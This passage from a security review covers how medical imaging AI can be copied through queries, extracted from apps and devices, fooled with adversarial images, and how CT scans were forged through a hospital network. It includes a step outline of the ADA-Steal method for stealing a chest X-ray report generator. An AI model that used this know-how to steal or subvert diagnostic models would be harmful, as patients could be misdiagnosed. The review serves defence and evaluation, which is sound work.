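| Inception-v3 | Random | 69.67% | 71.31% | 70.49% | 72.13% |
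| ViT (transformer) | Random | 62.30% | 67.21% | 65.57% | 72.13% |
| DeiT (transformer) | Random | 71.31% | 74.59% | 77.05% | 77.05% |

The second stage improved every copy on both measures. The DeiT was the most accurate copy, at 77.05%, but an attacker who wanted to make adversarial images would probably prefer the ResNet-50 that agreed with the target on 80.33% of images.

The best copy agreed with RadFormer no more often than an equally accurate model would have, even one developed without querying it. The percentages fit a test set of 122 images, of which RadFormer got 110 right. Any other model that got 110 right would have to agree with RadFormer on at least 98 of the 122, which is 80.33%. The queries were still useful if the attacker had no expert labels with which to train such a model. With so few test images, these percentages are also uncertain by about plus or minus seven points.

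QueryWise did less well on a second target, a ResNet-18 that sorts lung ultrasound images into COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy. The target scored 89.91%. A copy trained on 5,000 random queries scored 65.97%, and adding the second stage lowered this to 63.87%. Agreement with the target rose only from 70.59% to 71.22%, apparently three more images out of 476. The final copy recognised 33.12% of the COVID-19 images, compared with 83.43% for the target.

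### The comparison with radiologists

Raj and colleagues' best copy of RadFormer was 77.05% accurate on 122 images, and they call it a significant achievement that it beat two radiologists, who scored 70.00% and 68.30%. With that many images, the copy's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 84%, so its lead over the better radiologist could be chance. The radiologists' scores come from an earlier paper and don't correspond to whole numbers out of 122, so the radiologists may have read a slightly different set of images.

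The copy looks worse when judged on cancer alone. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader detects, and specificity is the share of cancer-free images that the reader clears. The last two columns apply these rates to 42 malignant and 80 other images, which appears to be the make-up of the test set.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
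| RadFormer | 92.86% | 90.00% | 3 | 8 |
| Best copy | 90% | 76% | 4 | 19 |
| Radiologist A | 70.70% | 87.30% | 12 | 10 |
| Radiologist B | 73.20% | 81.10% | 11 | 15 |

The copy missed far fewer cancers than radiologist A but raised nearly twice as many false alarms, so the two were wrong about whether a patient had cancer about equally often. The accuracy scores appear to count all three classes. If so, most of the copy's lead over radiologist A came from distinguishing normal gallbladders from those with benign disease.

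Missing fewer cancers may well be worth the extra false alarms. A copy that outperforms a radiologist is useful to a competitor who wants a working product, but that performance has little bearing on whether adversarial images made with the copy would fool RadFormer.

### How many queries are realistic

One conference reviewer recommended rejecting the paper, partly because 5,000 images is a lot for a medical dataset. Raj and colleagues replied that some attacks on ordinary image classifiers need millions of queries, and that unlabelled images are easier to collect than labelled ones. Who is right depends on the product, because anyone can download more than 100,000 chest X-rays, but there may be no public collection for a rare disease. The attacker in this experiment used four times as many images as RadFormer's developers had.

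Fewer queries generally mean a worse copy. In Raj and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs, the best copy of a model that recognises 200 bird species reached 20.21% accuracy with 5,000 hard labels. Atli and colleagues reached 70.9% on the same task with 100,000 sets of probabilities, although they used different networks. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries. Raj and colleagues report results for only one number of queries on their medical targets, so they don't show how much worse the copy would be with 1,000 or 500.

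A vendor can also count queries. At a tenth of a second each, 5,000 queries take about eight minutes, and a burst like that from a small clinic would be noticeable, but an attacker could spread the queries over a longer period. Query limits wouldn't stop an insider at a hospital that analyses 100 scans a day, because 50 days of ordinary use would produce 5,000 real images with the model's answers attached.

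### Defences against copying

Raj and colleagues tested three defences that alter the target model's answers to mislead anyone training a copy on them. Maximum Angular Deviation changes the probabilities to push the copy's training in a wrong direction. Gradient Redirection is similar but lets the defender choose the direction. Adaptive Misinformation gives misleading answers mainly to images that look unlike the target's training data.

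The experiments had to use a simplified RadFormer because the defences need gradients that the full model can't supply. They tested three ways of choosing the frames, including entropy, which picks the frames that the current copy is least sure about. The table shows accuracy.

| | No defence | Maximum Angular Deviation | Adaptive Misinformation | Gradient Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
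| Copy, random frames | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Copy, entropy | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
| Copy, k-Center | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

No defence lowered the accuracy of all three copies. Another reviewer objected that the defences did work in some cases, and Adaptive Misinformation appears useful against two of the methods, though it lowered the target's accuracy by about one image in 122. But an attacker can try several methods and keep the best copy. That copy scored 75.40% with no defence, 78.68% and 79.50% under two of the defences, and 72.95% under Adaptive Misinformation. Differences of a few points mean little with so few images, so probably none of the defences did much against an attacker who can choose among methods.

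Maximum Angular Deviation also caused the target model to misclassify about 11 more of the 122 images. Defences of this kind suit services that return probabilities, which the vendor can distort without changing the top answer. If a product returns only a diagnosis, the vendor can mislead an attacker only by giving a wrong diagnosis, and real patients may receive wrong diagnoses too.

A vendor could instead reject suspicious queries. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to separate the target's usual images from everything else, and it detected up to 99% of the attacker's photographs. They acknowledge that it fails if the attacker's images come from the same source as the training data. QueryWise uses real ultrasound frames, so a filter would probably have much more trouble detecting its queries.

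*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) recommends access controls, query rate limits, and watermarking, which builds a hidden signature into the model. A watermark may help a company prove that a rival's product is a copy, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a copy in private to compute adversarial images. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) presents a benchmark for language models that tests defences acting on the queries, the answers or the trained copy. It then lets the attacker rewrite the answers before training on them. Raj and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to a defence in this way.

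### Copying a report generator

A model that writes radiology reports seems harder to copy than a classifier, because it can produce so many different texts. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried to copy one without any medical images. Their target was CheXagent, a public model with about eight billion parameters that writes reports on chest X-rays.

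When they sent it ordinary photographs, it wrote short, repetitive reports that seldom mentioned a disease. A copy trained on these would learn little, so they devised a method called ADA-Steal to make the reports more varied:

1. Send 500 small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection to the target, and train a copy on its reports.
2. Ask an open language model, which sees no images, to invent descriptions of normal and abnormal chest X-rays.
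3. Use the copy's gradient to alter each photograph so that the copy's report moves towards an invented one.
4. Send the altered photographs to the target, and train the copy further on the new reports.

They repeated this until they had used 1,500 queries. The alteration is the one-step attack, aimed at a chosen text. (The paper's formula adds the sign of the gradient where it should subtract it, presumably a misprint.) At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the change would be easy to see if the scale runs from 0 to 1, but this doesn't matter because the images don't have to fool a person. For one altered photograph of a mushroom, CheXagent reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes.

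Shen and colleagues compared the copies' reports with radiologists' reports on 3,858 examinations from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They used three metrics, on which higher scores are better. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and RadGraph compares the findings and how they relate.

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, the target | 26.5 | 53.0 | 20.7 |
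| IDEFICS, a general-purpose model, before copying | 14.6 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| IDEFICS trained on unaltered photographs | 20.2 | 45.3 | 12.5 |
| IDEFICS with ADA-Steal | 23.2 | 49.0 | 15.6 |
| CheXagent's own architecture with ADA-Steal | 24.7 | 44.5 | 18.7 |

The copy in the last row started as CheXagent with its language component replaced by an ordinary one. The paper doesn't describe replacing the part that processes images, so this copy may already have had some of the target's medical training. The IDEFICS result is better evidence of what an outsider could do.

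It is doubtful that the IDEFICS copy learned much medicine. Shen and colleagues also used CheXbert, a program that identifies which of 14 findings a report mentions. On an accuracy measure called F1, averaged over the findings, the target scored 28.6 and the copy 7.9. The 7.9 seems to be a mistake, because the copy's scores on the 14 findings average only 3.9. The copy scored zero on seven findings, including pneumonia and fractures.

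They reject this measure because a text that only repeated the word "The" scored 4.7, higher than the copy trained on unaltered photographs. That is a fair objection to how CheXbert handles nonsense, but the copy's reports aren't nonsense, and CheXbert gave the target sensible scores. The copy may have learned how a normal report reads without learning to recognise most diseases.

All of these scores also measure accuracy, since they compare the output with radiologists' reports. When Shen and colleagues attacked a weaker target, Med-Flamingo, the copy's wording was closer to the radiologists' than the target's was (17.2 against 12.8 on ROUGE-L). IDEFICS had also scored higher than Med-Flamingo before any copying, at 14.6. A copy that is more accurate than its target is unlikely to be a faithful imitation of it.

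The researchers tested no defences, and argue that existing ones don't suit written reports, which have to stay truthful. A product that checks whether an image is a chest X-ray before analysing it would probably reject the mushroom images.

Later work has also copied medical models that handle only text. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 queries to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and trained a copy on 25,000 of the exchanges.

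### The missing experiment

None of these imaging studies used the copy to make the original misread a patient's scan. Raj and colleagues measured only the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the original. Shen and colleagues came closest, using the copy to compute image alterations that changed the original's reports. But the images were photographs, the alterations were visible, and the purpose was to get better training data. They don't report how often the original produced the intended text, and they mention attacks on it only as something a thief could do next. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* describes the whole sequence, from querying a medical model to fooling it, but its evidence comes from general studies of machine learning.

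The transfer experiments on medical models don't show whether training a surrogate on the target's answers would make attacks transfer better, because Bortsova and colleagues trained theirs on the true labels. Using the target's answers might help a great deal, or an agreement of 80% might be too low to make a difference.

The experiment looks easy to do because RadFormer and the code for QueryWise are both public. Someone could compute adversarial images on the copy, send them to RadFormer, and compare the damage with that caused by shuffled noise and by adversarial images computed on a surrogate trained on ordinary labels.

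### What a single query can reveal about a patient

Access to a model's outputs also creates a privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's image tries to find out whether the developers used it to train the model. Models tend to be slightly more confident about images they were trained on. The attacker submits the image and checks whether the model's confidence is more typical of models trained on that image or of models that weren't. This can take only one query, so limiting the number of queries doesn't prevent it.

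Earlier studies measured the attack's average success over a whole dataset, which is often little better than guessing. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study published in *Nature*, measured it for each patient instead. They used seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs and heart recordings. For each one they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about half of the models had seen any given image. Write $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ for the mean and spread of the confidence (on a logarithmic scale) of models that had trained on the image, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ for those that hadn't. The attack's AUC for that image is then

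$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the AUC is 0.5 and the attacker can only guess. For patients with several images, they took the highest score, because one recognised image is enough to give the patient away.

In every dataset, a small group of patients had very high scores even though the average was near chance. Larger models put more people at risk. With skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more under the smallest network, but about one in ten did under a large transformer, which was also the better diagnostician. (That dataset doesn't identify patients, so each image counted as a separate person.)

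Unusual patients were more exposed to the attack. Although the models were trained only to estimate breast density, mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the 1% most vulnerable to the attack as in the whole dataset.

These scores assume that the attacker knows both confidence distributions well, but a real attacker would have to estimate them. Knolle and colleagues tried this on two public chest X-ray models, using a third for comparison, and reached average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The images inside and outside each training set came from different hospitals, which may have made them easier to tell apart, though a real attacker could exploit the same difference.

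Revealing that someone's data was in a training set is often harmless. Knowing that a hospital used someone's chest X-ray reveals little, but if a model was trained only on cancer patients, knowing that someone's data was used reveals that the person has had cancer. Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that the risk grows as the group of patients becomes more specific.

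Knolle and colleagues recommend strict access controls or differential privacy, which adds random noise to each update of the weights during training to limit how much any one record can influence the model. In their tests, differential privacy lowered the risk for everyone. Full protection requires setting the limit per patient, because someone who contributes ten X-rays can influence the model ten times. Knolle says few hospitals or clinics use such tools.

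## Studies of models taken from apps and devices on sale

An attacker who has the product on their own phone or computer may be able to extract the original model. Copying a model from its answers to queries takes thousands of queries and produces only an imitation.

A vendor can't fully prevent this, because even a product with an encrypted model file has to decrypt the weights into memory to use them. Some encryption schemes allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, consider these far from practical because they slow the model down so much.

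### Files, memory and side channels

The review covers several ways to extract a model from a device. The easiest is to read the stored file. Anyone can download a phone app's package and open it, so an unencrypted model inside can simply be copied. If the file is encrypted, an attacker can instead read the model from memory, but this requires controlling the device and making the model run.

Side channels are physical traces that a computation leaves, such as its running time, power use or electromagnetic radiation. The type of trace determines what an attacker can learn and what access the attack requires.

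| Where the model is exposed | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | A copy of the installation files | The whole model, if the file is unencrypted |
| Memory during use | Control of the device, and a way to start the model | The whole model, even if the file is encrypted |
| Processor cache (timing) | A program running on the same processor | The architecture |
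| Power use or radiation | Measuring equipment at the device | The architecture and estimates of the weights |
| Link between processor and graphics card | A recorder attached to the link | The whole model, if the traffic is unencrypted |

Knowing only a model's architecture helps an attacker, because adversarial images usually transfer better from a surrogate model with the same architecture. But it helps much less than having the weights.

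### How many apps leave the model readable

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 popular Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found models in 1,468 of them. They counted a model as protected only if its file was encrypted, which they judged by how random its contents looked. By that test, 602 of these 1,468 apps (41%) didn't protect their models at all.

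The 41% figure depends heavily on the mix of stores. One Chinese store supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, and 66% of its apps had protected models, compared with only 26% of those from Google Play. The Google Play figure is probably the better starting point for apps sold in Europe or the United States, although it is based on just 178 apps.

Nayan and colleagues repeated the exercise on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards, counting models instead of apps. They found about 16,500 models, of which roughly 3,000 were distinct. They could read 33.83% of the distinct models and 48.81% of all the models. The share they could read had risen over the four years, even though researchers had published warnings and more defences had become available.

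Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, tested whether an attacker can use a model without taking it out of the app. An app contains code that prepares an image, passes it to the model and collects the answer. Their software finds that code and runs it on inputs the attacker chooses. They started with 427,471 of the most-installed free apps on Google Play in September 2021, narrowed these to 1,511 with working models, and reused the models in 1,250 of them (82.73%).

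This kind of reuse doesn't reveal the weights, so 82.73% is a rate of reuse, not extraction. It gives the attacker unlimited queries on their own phone, where the vendor can't count them. It also gets past some protections, because the app itself does any decrypting. The method worked on 38 of the 85 apps with encrypted models and 940 of the 1,025 that stored their models in an unusual format. It worked on 274 of the 401 apps with ordinary readable files, a lower rate than for the unusual formats, so a custom file format doesn't seem to hinder reuse.

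### Recovering encrypted models from memory

Sun and colleagues also tried to recover encrypted models from memory while the apps were running, using 82 apps. They managed to start the model in 29 and succeeded in recovering it from 18 of those. They report a success rate of 66% among apps that use protection, but 18 out of 29 is 62%, and this excludes the apps in which they could not start the model.

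Other researchers have since tested the same method, with mixed results.

| Study | Method | Encrypted cases tried | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Their own | 82 apps, of which 29 ran the model | 18 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Sun's | 10 models | 0 |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | Sun's | 21 models | 7 |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | An improved version | 21 models | 19 |

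The last two rows come from *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *THEMIS* improved on the older method mainly by recovering the description of a model's inputs and outputs, which the older method often missed. The extracted model was unusable without that description.

The failures are better evidence of the labour involved than of the strength of the encryption. Many apps didn't start their models until the user had registered with a local phone number or opened a bank account, which neither Sun's group nor Nayan's could do. Some apps also blocked the monitoring software. Sun and colleagues allowed two hours per app, but a thief who wanted a particular model could spend much longer.

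Sun and colleagues recovered the models from one lending app even though it had encrypted each model, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle again. Extracting a model from one app can also affect other products, because many developers buy the same model from a supplier. The models in those 18 apps appeared in 347 apps altogether.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One hadn't known its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

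### Side channels outside the laboratory

Nayan and colleagues tried two published side-channel attacks on models from real apps. The first works out a network's sequence of layers from its memory traffic. They reproduced the original paper's results, but the attack failed on the app models because their activity logs were incompatible with it. The second recovers weights by disturbing the memory chips until stored bits flip. They couldn't run it on the app models, and the published version supports only four outdated network designs or hardware set-ups (the review doesn't make clear which).

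Two graduate students had at most a week to get each project working, so the research software's failures do not prove that the attacks are impossible. A specialist who built the attack for one machine might well succeed. But the attacker usually has to run a program beside the model or share memory with it, and then store or send out large amounts of recorded data, which increases the risk of discovery.

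Someone with enough access to an ordinary hospital server to use side channels would probably find it easier to read the model from the disk or memory. Side channels matter more where the vendor has blocked both of those routes. Nayan and colleagues knew of no commercial defence against side-channel attacks.

### From a stolen file to an adversarial image

An attacker who has the model file may still be unable to compute gradients straight away. Developers convert a trained model into a compact format before putting it on a phone. The compact version keeps the weights and can analyse images, but the software that runs it cannot pass errors backwards through the network.

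Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, worked around this by training a surrogate model. They compared the layers and weights of the app's model with those of public pretrained networks and identified the one the developers had started from. Starting from the same network, they trained the surrogate on images that the app's model had labelled, then used it to compute adversarial images.

The study began with 63,112 apps from Google Play, of which 394 contained models in the most common phone format. Of these, 280 used only a standard Google component. Among the other 114 apps, 53 had models adapted from public networks. The attack succeeded on 38 of those 53 apps, or 71.7%. An app counted as fooled if altered images of a chosen class could deceive it, but the paper gives no minimum share of images that had to work.

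The most relevant case is an unnamed app that checks photographs for skin cancer. Huang and Chen altered 50 pictures of melanoma, and the app misclassified 47. In the example they print, the app's most likely answer for the altered picture was "not recognized", at 66%, with melanoma second at 19%. The app then told the user that they had healthy skin. Some of the danger therefore came from the app's design, since it shouldn't give that result when it can't recognise a lesion.

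In the study's comparison, an earlier attack that computed its images directly on the public starting network would have fooled this app about 60% of the time. An attacker may therefore need little more than the name of the starting network, which a vendor might publish in a paper about the product.

Huang and Chen don't report results for random noise of the same size, and they judged for themselves whether the changes were noticeable. They also don't report whether the attack still worked when someone photographed the altered picture with the phone, although the app normally gets its images from the phone's camera. It is also unclear who would carry out the attack. A person worried about a mole has no reason to alter the picture, so an outsider would need to get malicious software onto the phone.

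Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, converted phone models back into a form that supports gradients, which removed the need for a surrogate. They extracted 244 models from Google Play apps published in 2021 and 2022. Existing converters handled 16, while theirs handled 226 (92.6%). The 18 failures all involved operations that the apps' developers had written themselves or that the software no longer supported. For most models, the converted version's outputs differed from the original's by less than a thousandth of the output range.

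The researchers tested attacks on only nine models, chosen because suitable public test images existed. One of the nine classified skin cancer and was 80.6% accurate on clean images. For each model, they computed one set of adversarial images on the converted version and another on a surrogate, then gave both sets to the original phone model. The table shows how often projected gradient descent changed a correct answer from two of the nine models.

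| Total size of the change | Everyday objects, surrogate | Everyday objects, converted model | Skin cancer, surrogate | Skin cancer, converted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.56% | 89.03% | 0% | 1.91% |
| 0.1 | 5.62% | 96.14% | 0.31% | 20.58% |
| 1.0 | 10.23% | 99.65% | 3.02% | 100% |

The paper's main result is a rise in attack success from 10.23% to 89.03%, with changes to the image a hundred times smaller. Both figures are for the everyday-object model, which was by far the easiest of the nine to fool with tiny changes. Such changes almost never fooled the skin-cancer model. But with the largest changes, having the weights made attacks much more successful against every model. Attacks using surrogates succeeded on 2% to 41% of images, while those using the converted models succeeded on at least 96%.

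Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so it isn't comparable with $\varepsilon$, the limit on the change to any single pixel. Zhou and colleagues don't state the intensity scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, a size of 1.0 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image changes each colour value by about two-thirds of a grey level. A size of 0.01 would change each value by a hundredth of that, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase the change. The bottom row is therefore the most realistic, and also the most worrying for the skin-cancer model.

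The medical copying studies didn't test an attack in which someone copies a model through queries and then uses the copy against the original. Ren and colleagues come closest to that experiment, with a phone app's model that estimates whether a face is smiling. A surrogate trained on 3,000 of the model's outputs produced images that fooled the original 11% of the time, and training on 24,000 raised this to 42%. They didn't compare this with a surrogate trained on ordinary labels, so it isn't clear how much the app's outputs contributed.

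### Do the results carry over to hospital products?

None of these studies reports taking a model out of an authorised radiology product. Health apps of any kind are a small part of the evidence. Sun and colleagues found 50 apps with models in the stores' health categories, five of them on Google Play. The models they recovered from memory performed tasks such as tracking faces and reading identity cards. The skin-cancer apps are the most similar to a hospital product, but the papers don't state whether any regulator had authorised them.

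Levy and colleagues' claim that an attacker can usually buy a product and extract its model rests on an analogy with phone apps. The analogy holds in that a radiology model on a hospital's computer must also be readable when it runs, but reading it could take a very different amount of work.

A radiology company whose business depends on its models has more reason to protect them than the developer of a free photo app. There is some evidence for this among phone apps. SenseTime, a Chinese company, sells face-recognition models to other developers. More than 79% of the apps that used its software had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of apps that used Google's general-purpose TensorFlow software. Despite the encryption, Sun and colleagues recovered the model in 11 of the 16 SenseTime cases where they could start it.

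The biggest difference between phone apps and models on hospital servers is access. Anyone can install an app on a phone they fully control. To read a hospital server's memory, an attacker needs administrator rights, which some hospital staff have and an intruder would have to obtain. If the vendor supplies a sealed machine and manages it remotely, even the hospital's staff may not have those rights.

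An insider would have an easier time in other ways, though. The researchers' most common problem was getting the phone model to run at all, while a hospital's model may be running all day. Huang and Chen also report that some attacks failed for lack of suitable images, giving prostate cancer as an example, and a hospital has many such images.

The software format could make an attack easier or harder. If a product runs its model in the framework used for training, an attacker may be able to compute gradients without converting the model. Recovering a usable network is harder if the vendor has compiled the model into low-level code for a particular processor. Zhou and colleagues accept that their converter might not work on such formats, but they expect that someone could extend it.

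A vendor could find out whether the model in its own product can be extracted by having a security team try it on a normal installation, first with an ordinary user's access and then with an administrator's. Outside researchers could do the same, within legal limits on reverse engineering. Testing even two or three radiology products would provide better evidence than studying another hundred thousand phone apps.

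### Encryption, protected hardware and cloud-only delivery

Encrypting the stored file is worth doing and takes little computing time. On a phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds. Encryption stops people from harvesting models in bulk, and it protects a model on a stolen disk or backup, provided that the key isn't there too. Some app developers had shipped the key in the same package as the model. Encryption does little against someone who can read the device's memory, and it doesn't stop the reuse that Ren and colleagues demonstrated.

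Huang and Chen suggest encrypting the list of labels as well, because an attacker who doesn't know what a model's outputs mean will struggle to collect the right images. That may work for an obscure app, but a medical product's instructions tell the buyer what it detects.

A trusted execution environment deals with the memory problem more directly. It is a part of a processor that hides its contents from all other software on the machine, including the operating system, and the vendor can have the model decrypted and run only there. On phones, these environments have usually been too small and slow for a large network and have had no easy access to the graphics processor, which 54% of the apps in Sun and colleagues' sample used to speed up their models.

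One compromise is to run the most sensitive layers inside the protected area and the rest on the graphics processor, with the weights disguised. Nayan and colleagues got such a system working on the networks from the system's original paper, but couldn't test it on their app models. They also found that preparing a model for it took a lot of manual work. Splitting a network also creates traffic between the two parts, which an attacker can try to analyse.

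Graphics processors with their own protected areas now exist, and Huang and colleagues expect that they may remove some of these obstacles. Such hardware suits a hospital server better than a phone. But hiding the weights doesn't limit queries, so the machine's owner can still train a copy on the model's answers.

If the vendor keeps the model on its own servers, neither the hospital nor an intruder on its network ever holds the weights, and the vendor can limit queries. But the hospital has to send patients' images to another company and depends on a working connection, which may rule this out for urgent scans. A single break-in at the vendor could also expose the model that every customer uses.

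For models that do ship to customers, Huang and colleagues offer a form of watermarking. It changes some of the weights so that any picture containing a certain small pattern gets a particular wrong label. If the owner suspects that a rival has stolen the model, they send the rival's product pictures with the pattern and see whether the wrong label comes back. Earlier methods build in the mark during training, whereas this one works on apps that have already shipped, and Huang and colleagues have app stores in mind as the users. They marked the models in 327 of 403 apps (81.14%). (They found 1,345 unencrypted models in their sample, exactly the total that Huang and Chen give for theirs, so the two studies probably share many of the same apps.)

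In tests on ordinary image collections, the mark lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when plenty of suitable pictures were available, but by up to 12.8 points when the researchers had neither the labels nor matching pictures.

One of the apps that Huang and colleagues marked recognises skin cancer and has more than 100,000 downloads. They extracted its encrypted model in about a minute. After they marked the model, it gave other labels, such as nevus (an ordinary mole), to pictures of melanoma that contained the pattern. Anyone who learned the pattern could therefore make the app miss a melanoma without computing a gradient.

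## Hospital intrusion tests and the record of real incidents

An attacker who has computed an adversarial image still has to get it to the model. For an outsider, this means breaking into the hospital's systems and changing the right file before the model reads it. The best-known test of this step, *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), combined an authorised break-in at a hospital with software that adds lung cancer to CT scans or removes it.

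### An authorised break-in

With the hospital's permission, the researchers entered its radiology department at night and attached a small device to the connection between a CT scanner and the PACS. This took them 30 seconds. They could then control the device wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

To check that they could intercept and change images, the researchers scanned a medical dummy. The scan went to an internal web viewer without encryption. It also went to the PACS over an encrypted protocol, but the researchers could still read the image data. Within ten minutes they also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members, which other hospital software was sending in readable form.

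The company that supplied the PACS software, which had more than 2,000 installations, said its hospitals don't turn on encryption because it is "not common practice". Many hospitals also have old scanners and databases that don't support encryption.

The device sat between the scanner and everything else, so a change made there would reach the PACS, the radiologist and any model that reads the scan, even in a hospital where a router sends the model its own copy.

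The test took place at one hospital several years ago and required people on the premises. It used a dummy, so no altered scan of a patient went through the hospital to a diagnosis. The radiologists in the rest of the study read scans from a public collection.

### Forged nodules

CT-GAN is a pair of generative adversarial networks (GANs). Each GAN contains two networks trained against each other: one fills in a missing part of an image, and the other is trained to distinguish the result from a real image. Mirsky and colleagues trained the GANs to complete small cubes cut from 888 public lung scans, with the middle of each cube blanked out. One GAN learned from 169 large nodules (round growths that may be cancer), so it always fills the gap with a nodule. The other learned from tiny harmless nodules, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy. The software alters a scan in milliseconds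 without anyone operating it.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers had added cancer to 30 of these scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 untouched. Afterwards they told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the diagnosis the forger wanted.

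| | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 99% | 94% |
| After the warning | 60% | 87% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives 99.2% and 95.8% before the warning and 70% and 90% after it, which seem to be averages over the three radiologists and a cancer-detection program. The detailed counts for the first 80 scans differ again. In those counts, the radiologists still found cancer in 9 of their 90 readings of scans with cancer removed, a 90% success rate for the forger. The program, which had won a million-dollar competition in 2017, found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with cancer removed, although the paper states that it misdiagnosed every altered patient.

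The forgeries were convincing by any of these counts. The radiologists thought that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed follow-up. Before the warning, only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise around one removal. After the warning, the three identified 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected 5 of 23 untouched places.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested a cruder forgery, in which software pastes a ready-made nodule into the scan. One of the radiologists recognised all ten of these fakes. The researchers conclude that this method can't trick a radiologist, while CT-GAN succeeds nearly every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that radiologist was looking for fakes, but CT-GAN's near-perfect score came from radiologists who weren't.

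CT-GAN has been described as an effective adversarial attack on the detection program, but it forged the content of the scans without using adversarial noise. The study is still relevant to adversarial images because it showed that a device can gain access to scans, and a device that can replace part of a scan can also add a faint pattern to it.

Adding the right pattern in time may be harder. To compute a new pattern for each scan, the device would need a copy of the model and enough computing power to run it repeatedly before passing the scan on. If the device used a reusable pattern, like those Koga and Takemoto found by sending queries, it would only need to add that pattern to the pixels.

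### Imaging servers on the open internet

Some attackers wouldn't have to enter the building, because thousands of DICOM servers accept connections from anyone on the internet. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 of these servers with a quick search of Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Three later counts were done more carefully.

Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran their own internet scan in October 2025 for *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) also ran their own scan, in January 2026, for *Is That Really My X-Ray?*. The security company TrendAI used Shodan's data for *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* and removed results that didn't look like real imaging software.

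| Count | Date | Servers | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,780 | Servers that gave access to patient records without a login |
| TrendAI | November–December 2025 | 3,627 | Servers that answered as genuine DICOM software |
| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | 3,979 | Servers that accepted a connection and a test command without a login |

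The three counts are compatible, since the lowest comes from the strictest test. They don't show how fast the problem has grown since 2019, because their methods differ too much.

Yaben and colleagues show how easily a count of machines running DICOM can go wrong. Of the 6,646 that first appeared to be running it, 2,625 looked like decoys or faulty responders, for example because they claimed to offer the service on four or five ports at once. Another 42 refused the connection. None of the remaining 3,979 used encryption, and 1,551 ran software with publicly known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

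Not all of these servers belong to hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals, plus several to clinics. TrendAI identified 334 organisations, including universities and government bodies. But many of the servers hold real patients' data. Yaben and colleagues cite an earlier scan in which 3,806 servers exposed more than 16 million personal records.

An adversarial attack requires altering scans, not just reading records, and none of the three groups tried to alter anything on a stranger's server. The closest evidence is a laboratory test in which Yaben and colleagues installed four PACS servers and two image viewers and turned off the computer's firewall. By default, two of the products restricted who could connect, but every product let connected clients use the full set of DICOM commands, including storing images. So many of the exposed servers would probably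 accept an altered scan from a stranger.

A model might never analyse that scan. A hospital's model may analyse an X-ray within minutes of the examination, so an altered copy that arrives in the archive a day later would not affect the result. It is also unknown how many of the exposed servers supply images to a model.

Yaben and colleagues rechecked the same servers in April and May. About half had become unreachable by April, apparently mostly because addresses change and some installations are temporary. After the researchers passed on their findings, fewer than 5% of the changes they saw made a server meaningfully safer. Most of the software companies they contacted were resistant or sceptical, often blaming their customers' settings, and one treated the messages as spam.

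### What strangers do when they find a server

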